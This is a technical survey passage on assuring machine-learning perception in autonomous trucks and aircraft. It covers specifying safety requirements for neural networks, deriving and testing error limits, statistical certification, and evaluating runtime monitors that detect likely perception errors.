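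The layers limit the benefit of dynamic risk assessment. If the last layer enforces a worst-case gap of 36 m, the truck can never use the 25 m that the risk monitor would allow. Schneider and colleagues also suggest letting the risk assessment adjust the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This would allow the shorter gap, but if those rules are the last layer, safety would also depend on the risk monitor, which would then need the same level of assurance as the rules. An emergency brake that intervenes later avoids this conflict only if it can still stop the truck in time, which it cannot do at 25 m behind a car that brakes hard.

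The evidence may also come from a learned component. Kabir and colleagues take the validity of the speed limit as an input, and *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* extends the platoon's network to cover a classifier that sometimes misreads traffic signs.

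## Stating safety requirements for a learned component

ConSerts, fault trees and Bayesian networks all depend on a description of what each component should do and how it can fail. Engineers can write this description for a brake or a radio, but not a complete one for the neural network that a following truck uses to detect cars cutting in.

### Why the usual models do not fit

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component completely and check each more detailed version against the one before, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Engineers can trace a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to the hazard of hitting someone, but they struggle at the next step, which is to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Rules cover only some cases, because people learn such categories partly from examples. A training set supplies examples,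 but it doesn't specify the right answer for images it does not contain.

Even the examples depend on judgement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a half-hidden cyclist pushing a bicycle raises the same problem.

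*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The paper attributes the gap to unpredictable surroundings, complex systems, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Developers who use machine learning no longer have to write the rule, which seems to close the gap, but they then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody has fully stated. For example, a network might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person sees no difference between the two frames.

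A fault tree needs a failure probability, but the usual constant failure rate does not suit a trained network. Engineers can give a speed sensor a constant rate because it wears out at an unpredictable moment. A trained network whose weights are fixed gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. If the network misses a pale trailer against a bright sky, it will miss the trailer every time it receives that image, and so will an identical network in another truck. A second copy installed as a backup therefore adds no protection against this error.

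Conventional software also fails systematically. Aviation guidelines therefore assign no failure probability to software and rely on rigorous development, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. This approach works because engineers can read a program, find the faulty line and correct it. A network's behaviour is spread across as many as millions of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for "trailer". Retraining on slightly different data can completely rearrange the weights. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software components do not apply to learned ones. One of the inapplicable techniques is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes.

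### Properties that every correct output must have

Engineers can still write a partial specification, which states some properties of a correct output without defining it completely. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. If the network reports a taller one, software can reject the detection. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a longer report by Salay and Czarnecki, describes several forms of partial specification:

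- A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian, as the height limit does. Anything that violates it is not a pedestrian.
- A sufficient condition holds only for pedestrians. An upright figure with a connected head, torso, two arms and two legs meets it, but someone in a wheelchair is a pedestrian too and does not.
- An invariant is a change to the image that should not affect the output. For a network *F* and a change *g*, *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. Moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right, for instance, should not make the detection disappear.

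Developers can use these properties to check training data, guide training and test the finished network. The truck can also check some of them while it is operating.

The main weakness is that the properties often contain terms that are just as hard to define. "Leg" and "torso" have no complete definition in pixels either, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The height limit avoids this problem if another sensor can measure height, but the limit only catches false detections. When the network misses a trailer, there is no detection to check, and for a following truck a miss is more dangerous than a false detection.

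Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. "Detect all obstacles within 10 meters" covers pedestrians, and conventional software can meet it using radar or laser sensors. Salay and Czarnecki would prohibit machine learning wherever a programmed component performs acceptably. This seems a sensible default for a truck that only needs to avoid whatever enters the gap, but reading a speed-limit sign still requires recognition.

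### A restricted operating domain

Engineers can also limit where and when the component operates. Burton and colleagues describe highway systems that drive only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking, and driverless city vehicles that stay within mapped areas. A platoon could restrict its camera network to highways in daylight without snow. The network would then handle fewer kinds of image, so engineers could test it more thoroughly, but the function would be unavailable outside those conditions.

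A domain description lists a limited number of features, such as road type, weather and light. The scene with the pale trailer against the bright sky matches all of them. Pai argues that failures caused by unusual inputs reveal an inadequate definition of the domain, so developers should include abnormal and extreme inputs in the definition from the start. But a definition that has to cover every unusual trailer is as hard to complete as a definition of "trailer". The truck also needs a monitor to detect when it leaves the domain.

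### Error limits for each class and condition

Engineers who can't exclude errors can limit how often they occur. One overall accuracy figure is too crude for this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) notes that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. It also describes a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%). Average accuracy on such data is a poor measure of how well the model works for women. For the truck, engineers would set separate error limits for motorcycles, cars and trailers, and for rain, darkness and low sun.

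Pai shows how to derive a limit from a safety target for the whole system. In the example, a network looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if it finds one. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2·10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the system fails with probability

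Σ C(12, *i*) · *pⁱ* · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the target at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which brings the failure probability down to about 5·10⁻⁵. So a network that misses the sign in every tenth image could still be good enough.

This calculation depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next. If glare hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and finds the others every time. It still meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but the system fails in 10% of operations, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that video frames are not independent and uses the assumption only to set the requirements. Engineers then have to verify these requirements, including the target for the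 whole taxi operation, with realistic image sequences.

### Working backwards from what the system tolerates

A limit on a network's error restricts harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a truck has to stay at least 36 m behind a car, aims for 45 m, and relies on a network to estimate the distance. Underestimating the distance only makes the truck drop back further than necessary, so the safety requirement is that the network must not overestimate it by more than 9 m. Engineers can derive this requirement from the truck's braking and control software, without examining the network.

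Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automate this kind of reasoning. Their example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and the angle at which it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35° away from it. The method has three steps:

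1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, and confirm that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct.
2. Software then lets the network report anything at all, and finds the sequences of reports that lead to a violation.
3. It works backwards from each violation and prohibits the reports that make it unavoidable.

The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe. It rules out dangerous behaviour by the network and nothing else.

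The coarsest model has three ranges for position and three for direction, so the network has nine possible reports. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12° to the right. The controller steers left if the network reports this correctly, places the aircraft near the centre but pointing right, or places it far to the right but pointing straight ahead. These three reports are acceptable, and each of the other six leads to a violation. If the aircraft is equally far to the right but pointing straight ahead, only three of the nine reports are dangerous. The accuracy the network needs therefore depends on the situation, and a single error rate cannot express this.

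Păsăreanu and colleagues concede that proving a real network always satisfies the assumption may be infeasible. Developers can instead test for violations, or a monitor can stop the aircraft when one occurs. Stopping works for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a truck in a platoon needs a better response. The aircraft's monitor usually has no access to the true position, so it has to check a stricter version of the assumption that uses only the network's reports. In simulated operation with error rates measured on 11,108 images, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the journey got longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. The companion study *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses measured error rates to calculate the risk for the whole aircraft.

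The models also grow quickly. Increasing the number of position ranges from three to 101 raises the number of states from 99 to 92,709 and the computing time from 0.08 s to 82 s. This is manageable for one aircraft, but several trucks that react to each other would need a much larger model.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a similar idea, the perception contract, which lists the outputs that the network may give for each true state. Engineers can prove that a car stays in its lane if the network's outputs stay within the contract. They rely on testing to check that condition, so confidence that the car will stay in its lane depends on the quality of the test data.

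### From a system requirement to a tested network

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, puts this work in order. It has six stages, and each adds a part to the safety case:

1. Scope: engineers assign a requirement from the system's safety analysis to the learned component. For example, when a car is 50 m from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
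2. Requirements: they translate this into measurable terms. The component might have to locate a person to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also do so in all expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.
3. Data: they specify which images they need, such as pictures from every time of day taken at the height of the vehicle's camera. They collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
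4. Learning: developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and select the model that best meets the requirements.
5. Verification: engineers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model and test it as part of the system.

A problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For instance, if the model makes more errors in bright sunlight, the team may have to collect more such images and retrain it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

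The second stage is the weak point, because the method includes no explanation of why 5 pixels and 0.93 are safe enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (the lead author of AMLAS) write that AMLAS sets out what engineers must demonstrate but provides no detailed technique for doing so. Pai's calculation and the backwards analysis of TaxiNet could fill part of this gap, though each covers only one simple task. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti still see gaps to close before AI-based systems can be assured as well as conventional ones.

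### How many tests an error limit needs

Once engineers have set an error limit *p*, they have to show that the network meets it. If the true error probability were *p*, the network would pass *n* independent tests without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 99% confidence that the true value is lower, this probability must be at most 1%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln(100)/*p* ≈ 4.6/*p*

A limit of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires about 46,000 tests without a single error. If one error occurs, the number rises to about 66,000. For 10⁻⁹, engineers need 4.6 billion error-free tests. Aviation uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for its most critical functions, which would require 4.6 billion error-free hours, or about 525,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 trucks driving day and night would need more than 52 years to accumulate that many hours.

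The tests also have to be independent. At ten frames per second, 46,000 frames is only 77 minutes of video, which may show a few hundred different vehicles. Counting each encounter with a vehicle as one test is safer than counting each frame. If separate limits apply to three types of vehicle in 20 combinations of weather and light, engineers need 60 sets of 46,000 tests, or nearly 2.8 million in total.

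The result remains valid only while the truck encounters the same mix of inputs. Pai defines the failure probability of a network as the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(error) = Σ P(*x*), over every input *x* with a wrong output

Suppose the network misses 0.1% of cars in ordinary light and 5% in low sun. If 2% of encounters take place in low sun, the overall error rate is

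0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2%

If the truck moves to a route where the share is 20%, the rate rises to about 1.1%. The same network now fails more than five times as often. If engineers have measured the failure rate in each condition separately, they can recalculate the overall rate for the new route. They can't do this for a condition that was missing from the tests, such as a new type of trailer.

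### A proposal to certify networks statistically

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose turning such tests into an official certificate. First, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. The developer then estimates the network's failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

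- RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many random variations of it.
- For each variation, it records the highest confidence that the network assigns to any wrong answer.
- It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would exceed a chosen threshold.
- gRoMA averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to add a safety margin.

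The proposal's advantages are that the authority has to state openly how much risk it accepts and that an outside tester can repeat the procedure without access to the network's weights. Levy and Perl give the example of an emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a confidence of 99%. They write that the developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give that size or report any measurements.

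For a margin *t* and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

*n* ≥ ln(100)/(2*t*²)

Even if the estimated failure probability were zero, the margin could not exceed 10⁻⁹, because the certificate requires the sum of the two to stay below the limit. A margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3·10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second.

| Error limit | Error-free tests | Images with Hoeffding's inequality |
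|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 460 | 23,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

The inequality is so demanding because it allows for widely scattered results, even though results close to zero hardly vary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and may reject networks that are safe enough. At a limit of 10⁻⁹, it would reject every network in practice. It is workable for looser limits. Pai, for example, uses a two-sided version with a tolerance of 0.012 and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, which requires 26,393 independent images.

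A better inequality would not solve the other problems. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, too far for a few thousand variations to check. In one comparison, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by up to 0.17 percentage points. This is a good result for a probability near 94%, but the difference is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a trailer that it always misses never enters the calculation. Finally, the limit applies to an hour of driving, while the tools estimate the probability for a disturbed image, and Levy and Perl do not convert one into the other.

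A more realistic approach is to demand less of the network. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone can make the error rate low enough at high integrity levels, and they recommend redundancy, such as several recognisers with different models and training sets. If a camera network misses one vehicle in 10,000, a radar misses one in 100,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only once in a billion encounters. Engineers can test the two separately with about half a million encounters. But heavy rain can impair both at once, and confirming the combined rate directly would again take 4.6 billion tests. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence based on how the sensors work and what can disturb them.

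## Detecting when a learned component is likely to be wrong

Testing can show that a camera network misses one vehicle in 10,000, but not which vehicle it will miss. A truck following another vehicle also needs a way to detect whether the output it is about to use is wrong. A monitor estimates this during operation, usually without access to the correct answer.

The network's own confidence seems the obvious guide. Most classifiers give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the simplest monitor rejects an output whose highest score is too low. But a network can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out. Their survey sorts monitors by whether they watch the network's input, its internal values or its output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring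 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also list checks on whether outputs are consistent. That gives four types:

- Input monitors check whether the data resemble what the network saw in training.
- Activation monitors check whether the values inside the network look normal.
- Uncertainty monitors estimate how likely an output is to be wrong.
- Consistency monitors compare outputs with each other, over time or between sensors.

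### Inputs: SafeML

SafeML measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, applied a version called SafeML II to a network that recognises German traffic signs:

1. After training, the software stores the distribution of each feature for each class of sign. An image has 30 × 30 pixels, so there are 900 features in each of three colours.
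2. In operation, it collects a window of images, here 15, and sorts them by the network's answers.
3. It measures the distance between the images in the window and the training images of the class that the network chose.
4. It checks whether the distance could be due to chance.
5. It accepts the network's answers if the distance is below a threshold. If the distance is slightly above, it collects more data, and if it is far above, it asks the driver to decide.

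The software can measure the distance in several ways. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of training values that are at most *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share for the window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

If 20% of the training values but 60% of the recent values lie below a given brightness level, *D* is at least 0.4. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

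Sorting by the network's answers lets the method respond to errors. If the network mistakes 80 km/h signs for 60 km/h signs, the software compares them with training images of 60 km/h signs, and the distance should grow.

With only 15 images, a distance of 0.2 can easily arise by chance. SafeML II therefore calculates a p-value by bootstrapping. In the usual procedure, the software pools the training and window values, draws two random sets from the pool and measures the distance between them. It does this 1,000 times. If 300 of the random distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.3. SafeML II keeps only distances with a p-value below 0.05. A discarded distance doesn't show that the window matches the training data, because the window may have been too small to reveal a difference.

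*Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), chooses the window size using power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a classifier of driving styles in the CARLA simulator, the test needed 91 samples. They added a margin and used 120, which took 4 s to collect at 30 frames per second. A truck at 25 m/s covers 100 m in that time. As in testing, successive frames also provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

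In these tests, wrongly classified data were clearly further from the training data. For one classifier, the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.083 for wrong outputs and 0.019 for correct ones. But Farhad and colleagues counted a window as wrong only if all 120 outputs were wrong, and as correct at an accuracy of 80%. The test therefore provides little evidence about a window with 60 errors. Even with this easy distinction, the monitor did much worse on dangerous drivers than on moderate ones.

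SafeML suits gradual changes, such as a lens getting dirty or a truck entering a region with different signs. Aslansefat and colleagues concede that it may not respond in time to a sudden shift. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* passes SafeML's result to a Bayesian network to help estimate the whole system's risk.

### Activations: boxes around normal values

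A network turns an image into successive layers of numbers before it produces an answer. A box monitor learns which numbers normally accompany a correct answer. Dario and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They run the training images through the network and record the values in the last layer before the output.
2. They keep only the values from correct detections and sort them into groups.
3. Around each group, they draw the smallest box that contains all its values.
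4. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside every box.

Suppose the layer has two values, and correct detections of cars have a first value between 2 and 5 and a second between −1 and 1. A detection with the values 3 and 4 is outside this box because its second value is above 1, so the monitor rejects it.

Unlike SafeML, this check needs only one image. However, a single outlier can stretch a box until it covers many wrong outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. On average, the monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The improvement is small, but it requires no extra computation at runtime.

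### Uncertainty: repeated runs and error bounds

A monitor can expose a network's uncertainty by disturbing the network slightly and checking whether its answer changes. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) applies this method to a drone that needs a safe place to land. A network assigns each pixel of the camera image to a category such as road, tree or low vegetation. The monitor then uses Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the network several times on the area around a possible landing spot, each time with a random part of the network switched off.

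For each category, the monitor calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores and uses the cautious value *μ* + 3*σ*. If "road" has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its value is 0.4. This is above a threshold of 0.3, so the pixel might be road, and the monitor rejects the spot. The drone then checks the next one. A truck has no such list of alternatives when its monitor rejects an output. The repeated runs also take time.

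An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network alone and attaches an error bound to each output from outside. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, and Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe the steps in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*:

1. Engineers list factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness, distance or a dirty lens.
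2. Software learns a decision tree that divides situations into groups with similar error rates. One group might be pedestrians more than 15 m away in rain.
3. With fresh, representative data, the software counts the errors in each group and calculates an upper bound on the true rate.
4. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and attaches its bound to the output.
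5. It also estimates the probability that the network is being used outside its intended scope, for example from the vehicle's location.

A Wilson interval is one way to calculate the bound. If a share *p* of *n* test outputs in a group were wrong, the bound is

*u* = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is about 2.33 for 99% confidence. With 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, the bound is 3.3%. With two errors in 100, the observed rate is also 2%, but the bound is 8.5% because there is less evidence.

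Kläs and Sembach assume that the output is always wrong for inputs outside the intended scope. If an input has a 1% probability of being outside that scope, the bound of 3.3% rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.967, or about 4.3%.

A safety engineer can read the tree and check whether its divisions make sense, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the divisions are abrupt, so a pedestrian at 14.9 m may get a very different bound from one at 15.1 m. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps. All of them worked, but the results were harder to interpret and took longer to compute.

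A more basic limit is that the bound applies to a group of cases as a whole. The pale trailer that the network always misses may belong to a clear-weather group with an error rate of 1%. The wrapper can separate such cases from the rest of the group only if engineers thought of a factor that distinguishes them.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can check whether a network's outputs are consistent over time without analysing the network itself. For example, a vehicle that the network has tracked for a second should not vanish from the next frame. The monitor can also use agreement between frames to refine an estimate of how likely the network is to be wrong, as Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) propose in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*.

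Suppose that a network reads the same sign in three frames, gives the same answer each time, and has error estimates of 10%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying them gives 0.2%, but this is correct only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest gives 10%, and taking the highest gives 20%. Groß and colleagues instead let a decision tree learn the combined error rate from four facts about the series:

- the share of frames that agree with the combined answer
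- the number of frames so far
- the number of different answers
- the total certainty of the frames that agree

The test used images from 1,307 approaches to traffic signs, with added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. Combining frames made the answers more accurate, and the four facts improved the error estimates.

Agreement between frames is weak evidence that the network is right if every frame has the same problem. If glare hides the pale trailer from the camera in all ten frames, the network may miss it every time. A comparison with radar could reveal this error, because the glare does not affect radar. Radar cannot read a speed limit, so to check one the truck would need a map or a message from another vehicle.

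### Unusual inputs or wrong outputs

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should try to detect. Much of the work on monitoring targets out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data. Guérin and colleagues argued that the proper target is out-of-model-scope inputs, on which the network is wrong. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output and Ω(*x*) the correct answer, a perfect monitor rejects *x* exactly when

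*f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*)

Some earlier researchers had judged monitors by the errors they caught, but Guérin and colleagues named this approach and tested what difference it makes.

Unusual inputs and wrong outputs don't always coincide. A network can correctly recognise a truck in an unusually bright image and misread an ordinary one. It is also unclear when an input becomes unusual. As Guérin and colleagues increased the brightness of their test images, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. These figures don't show when the images left the training distribution.

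The main experiment paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unusual ones. The unusual images showed unknown objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks. Testing each pairing on two networks gave 54 scenarios. Since it was known which images were unusual, the experiment could simulate a monitor that detects all of them and never raises an alarm for an ordinary image.

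Even in the unknown-object scenario, where it did best, this perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It missed more in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many correct outputs. Six real monitors also ranked differently depending on whether the task was to find errors or unusual images. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious only when the task was to find errors.

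These results are strong evidence against judging a monitor only by how well it recognises unusual inputs. They don't show that monitoring inputs is useless, because engineers can use a monitor that rejects unusual inputs and still judge it by the errors it prevents.

### What a monitor is worth

Suppose that a network errs on 2% of inputs, and that its monitor accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. For 10,000 inputs, the result is:

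| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Wrong outputs | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The error rate among accepted outputs falls from 2% to about 0.68% (60 of 8,880), but the monitor rejects about 11% of all outputs, and seven out of eight rejections are unnecessary.

Three measures describe this exchange. In their simplest form, they are shares of all inputs:

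- Safety gain is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor refuses, here 1.4%.
- Residual hazard is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 0.6%.
- Availability cost is the share of correct outputs that it refuses, here 9.8%.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the original error rate of 2%.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) introduced these measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, using a more general definition. They estimate how safely and how successfully the system would continue after each output, with and without the monitor, so an error that leads to a collision counts for more than one that only slows the truck.

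The general form also allows for harm caused by refusals. If the truck brakes sharply whenever its monitor refuses an output, the truck behind may hit it. The example has 980 unnecessary refusals and 140 prevented errors. If an unnecessary refusal does more than a seventh as much harm as an accepted error, the safety gain is negative and the truck is safer without the monitor. Engineers therefore need to know what the truck does after an alarm to evaluate a monitor.

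### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare types of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

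The aircraft has three monitors, which work in sequence:

- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach.
- An input monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and the variety of pixel values. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- An activation monitor uses the boxes described above.

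In the table, the last column follows from the published figures in the other three.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

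Together, the monitors catch 48% of the errors, but they refuse 41% of all images. That is only slightly better than refusing 41% at random, which would catch 41% of the errors. The input monitor alone refuses 19% of images and gains 4.1 percentage points, whereas refusing the same share at random would gain 3.9. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types of monitor complement each other, but only the activation monitor clearly beats chance, with about twice the gain of random refusals.

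The input monitor did better in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues added fog, noise, blur or extra brightness to the test images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The input monitor caught every error, but the activation monitor caught few and accepted wrong outputs on 77% of all images. The noise apparently disturbs the values that the activation monitor relies on as well as the network's answer.

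It did so by refusing every image. Even with the weakest noise, it refused 99.8% of them, although the network was right on 68%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such disturbances are rare. Defective cameras may be rare, but a truck in northern Europe will meet fog every winter. Dario and colleagues agree that the loss of availability is still too great for use in safety-critical systems.

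The two experiments suggest that input and activation monitors can complement each other. Engineers should judge every monitor by the errors it prevents, as Guérin and colleagues demand, but they may still need an input monitor to recognise conditions in which the activation monitor is unreliable too. This study does not establish how large the benefit would be with better monitors, because it used simple ones and a network that was wrong on one in five images.

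### Setting the threshold without knowing the threat

Most monitors calculate a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the monitor's average performance over all possible thresholds. A high average shows that a good threshold exists, but engineers may still be unable to find it before the truck encounters fog, an unknown kind of trailer or an attack.

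Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much the choice of examples used to set a monitor's threshold matters. They did 864 runs, covering 24 combinations of images, network and monitor, nine threats, and four sets of examples for each threat: ordinary images only, ordinary images plus the threat itself, ordinary images plus the eight other threats, and all of these together.

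In 116 of those runs, the resulting monitor refused every input. This happened because Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. If 80% of the examples are errors, a monitor that catches 70% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs has an F1 score of 0.81, while a monitor that refuses everything scores 0.89.

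One remedy is to balance the number of correct and wrong examples. Another is to use a different measure, the geometric mean:

*g* = √(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted)

For the first monitor, *g* is √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.79. For the monitor that refuses everything, it is 0.

With these remedies, thresholds worked best when engineers had examples of the actual threat. This is the least realistic case, since developers who have such examples would normally use them to train the network. Examples of other threats were not an adequate substitute, because those threats differed so much that their scores spread too widely to reveal a good threshold. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary images and the geometric mean. Published results for monitors may therefore be too optimistic if researchers tuned the threshold on the same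 threat they used for testing.

Newer methods try to give guarantees for the alarm threshold. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for learned functions that are meant to prove that a system stays within safe states. The monitor accumulates evidence against such a function and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. If the allowed probability of a false alarm is *α*, the threshold ends at 1/*α*, which is 100 when *α* is 1%. It can start higher and fall during the run, which makes early alarms less likely. The false-alarm probability stays within *α* over the entire run, even though the monitor checks the evidence repeatedly.

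*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using a single threshold chosen to keep the monitor's risks within provable limits. Researchers have proposed ways to adjust SafeML's threshold automatically, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes tuning it as a challenge.

Setting a limit on false alarms is easier than setting one on missed errors, because engineers need to know only how the system behaves when nothing is wrong. To limit missed errors, they need examples of errors, which they do not have for threats that have not appeared yet.

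### Silent misses, alarm floods and late alarms

If the camera network fails to detect a car that is cutting in and the monitor accepts the output, the monitor's log shows a normal journey. Engineers can find some of these silent misses by recording each time the radar detects a vehicle and the camera does not. Errors that both sensors share may stay hidden until someone labels the recordings by hand or the truck hits something.

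Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs. At ten outputs per second, this causes a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the truck opens its gap each time, the platoon never drives close together. The operator will easily notice so many alarms and be tempted to raise the threshold. This removes false alarms, but the monitor then accepts some wrong outputs it would have refused, and these become silent misses.

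The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms. *TERMon* (2026) checks eight features of each output and combines the results over time to detect lasting problems while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit. If 5% of correct outputs cause an alarm and these alarms are independent, three in a row occur about once every 14 minutes. In practice they will occur more often, because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next.

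Waiting for a third alarm takes another 0.2 s, two thirds of a 0.3 s gap. A correct alarm can still come too late to act on. *ProbGuard* (2025) addresses this by predicting the probability that a vehicle will remain safe and raising an alarm when that probability falls below a threshold. In the paper's comparison, an older monitor with a fixed threshold gave no advance warning in two driving scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard had no false alarms on safe test drives, but at that setting it raises no alarm until an accident or other violation is more likely than not. Each prediction takes about 0.1 s.

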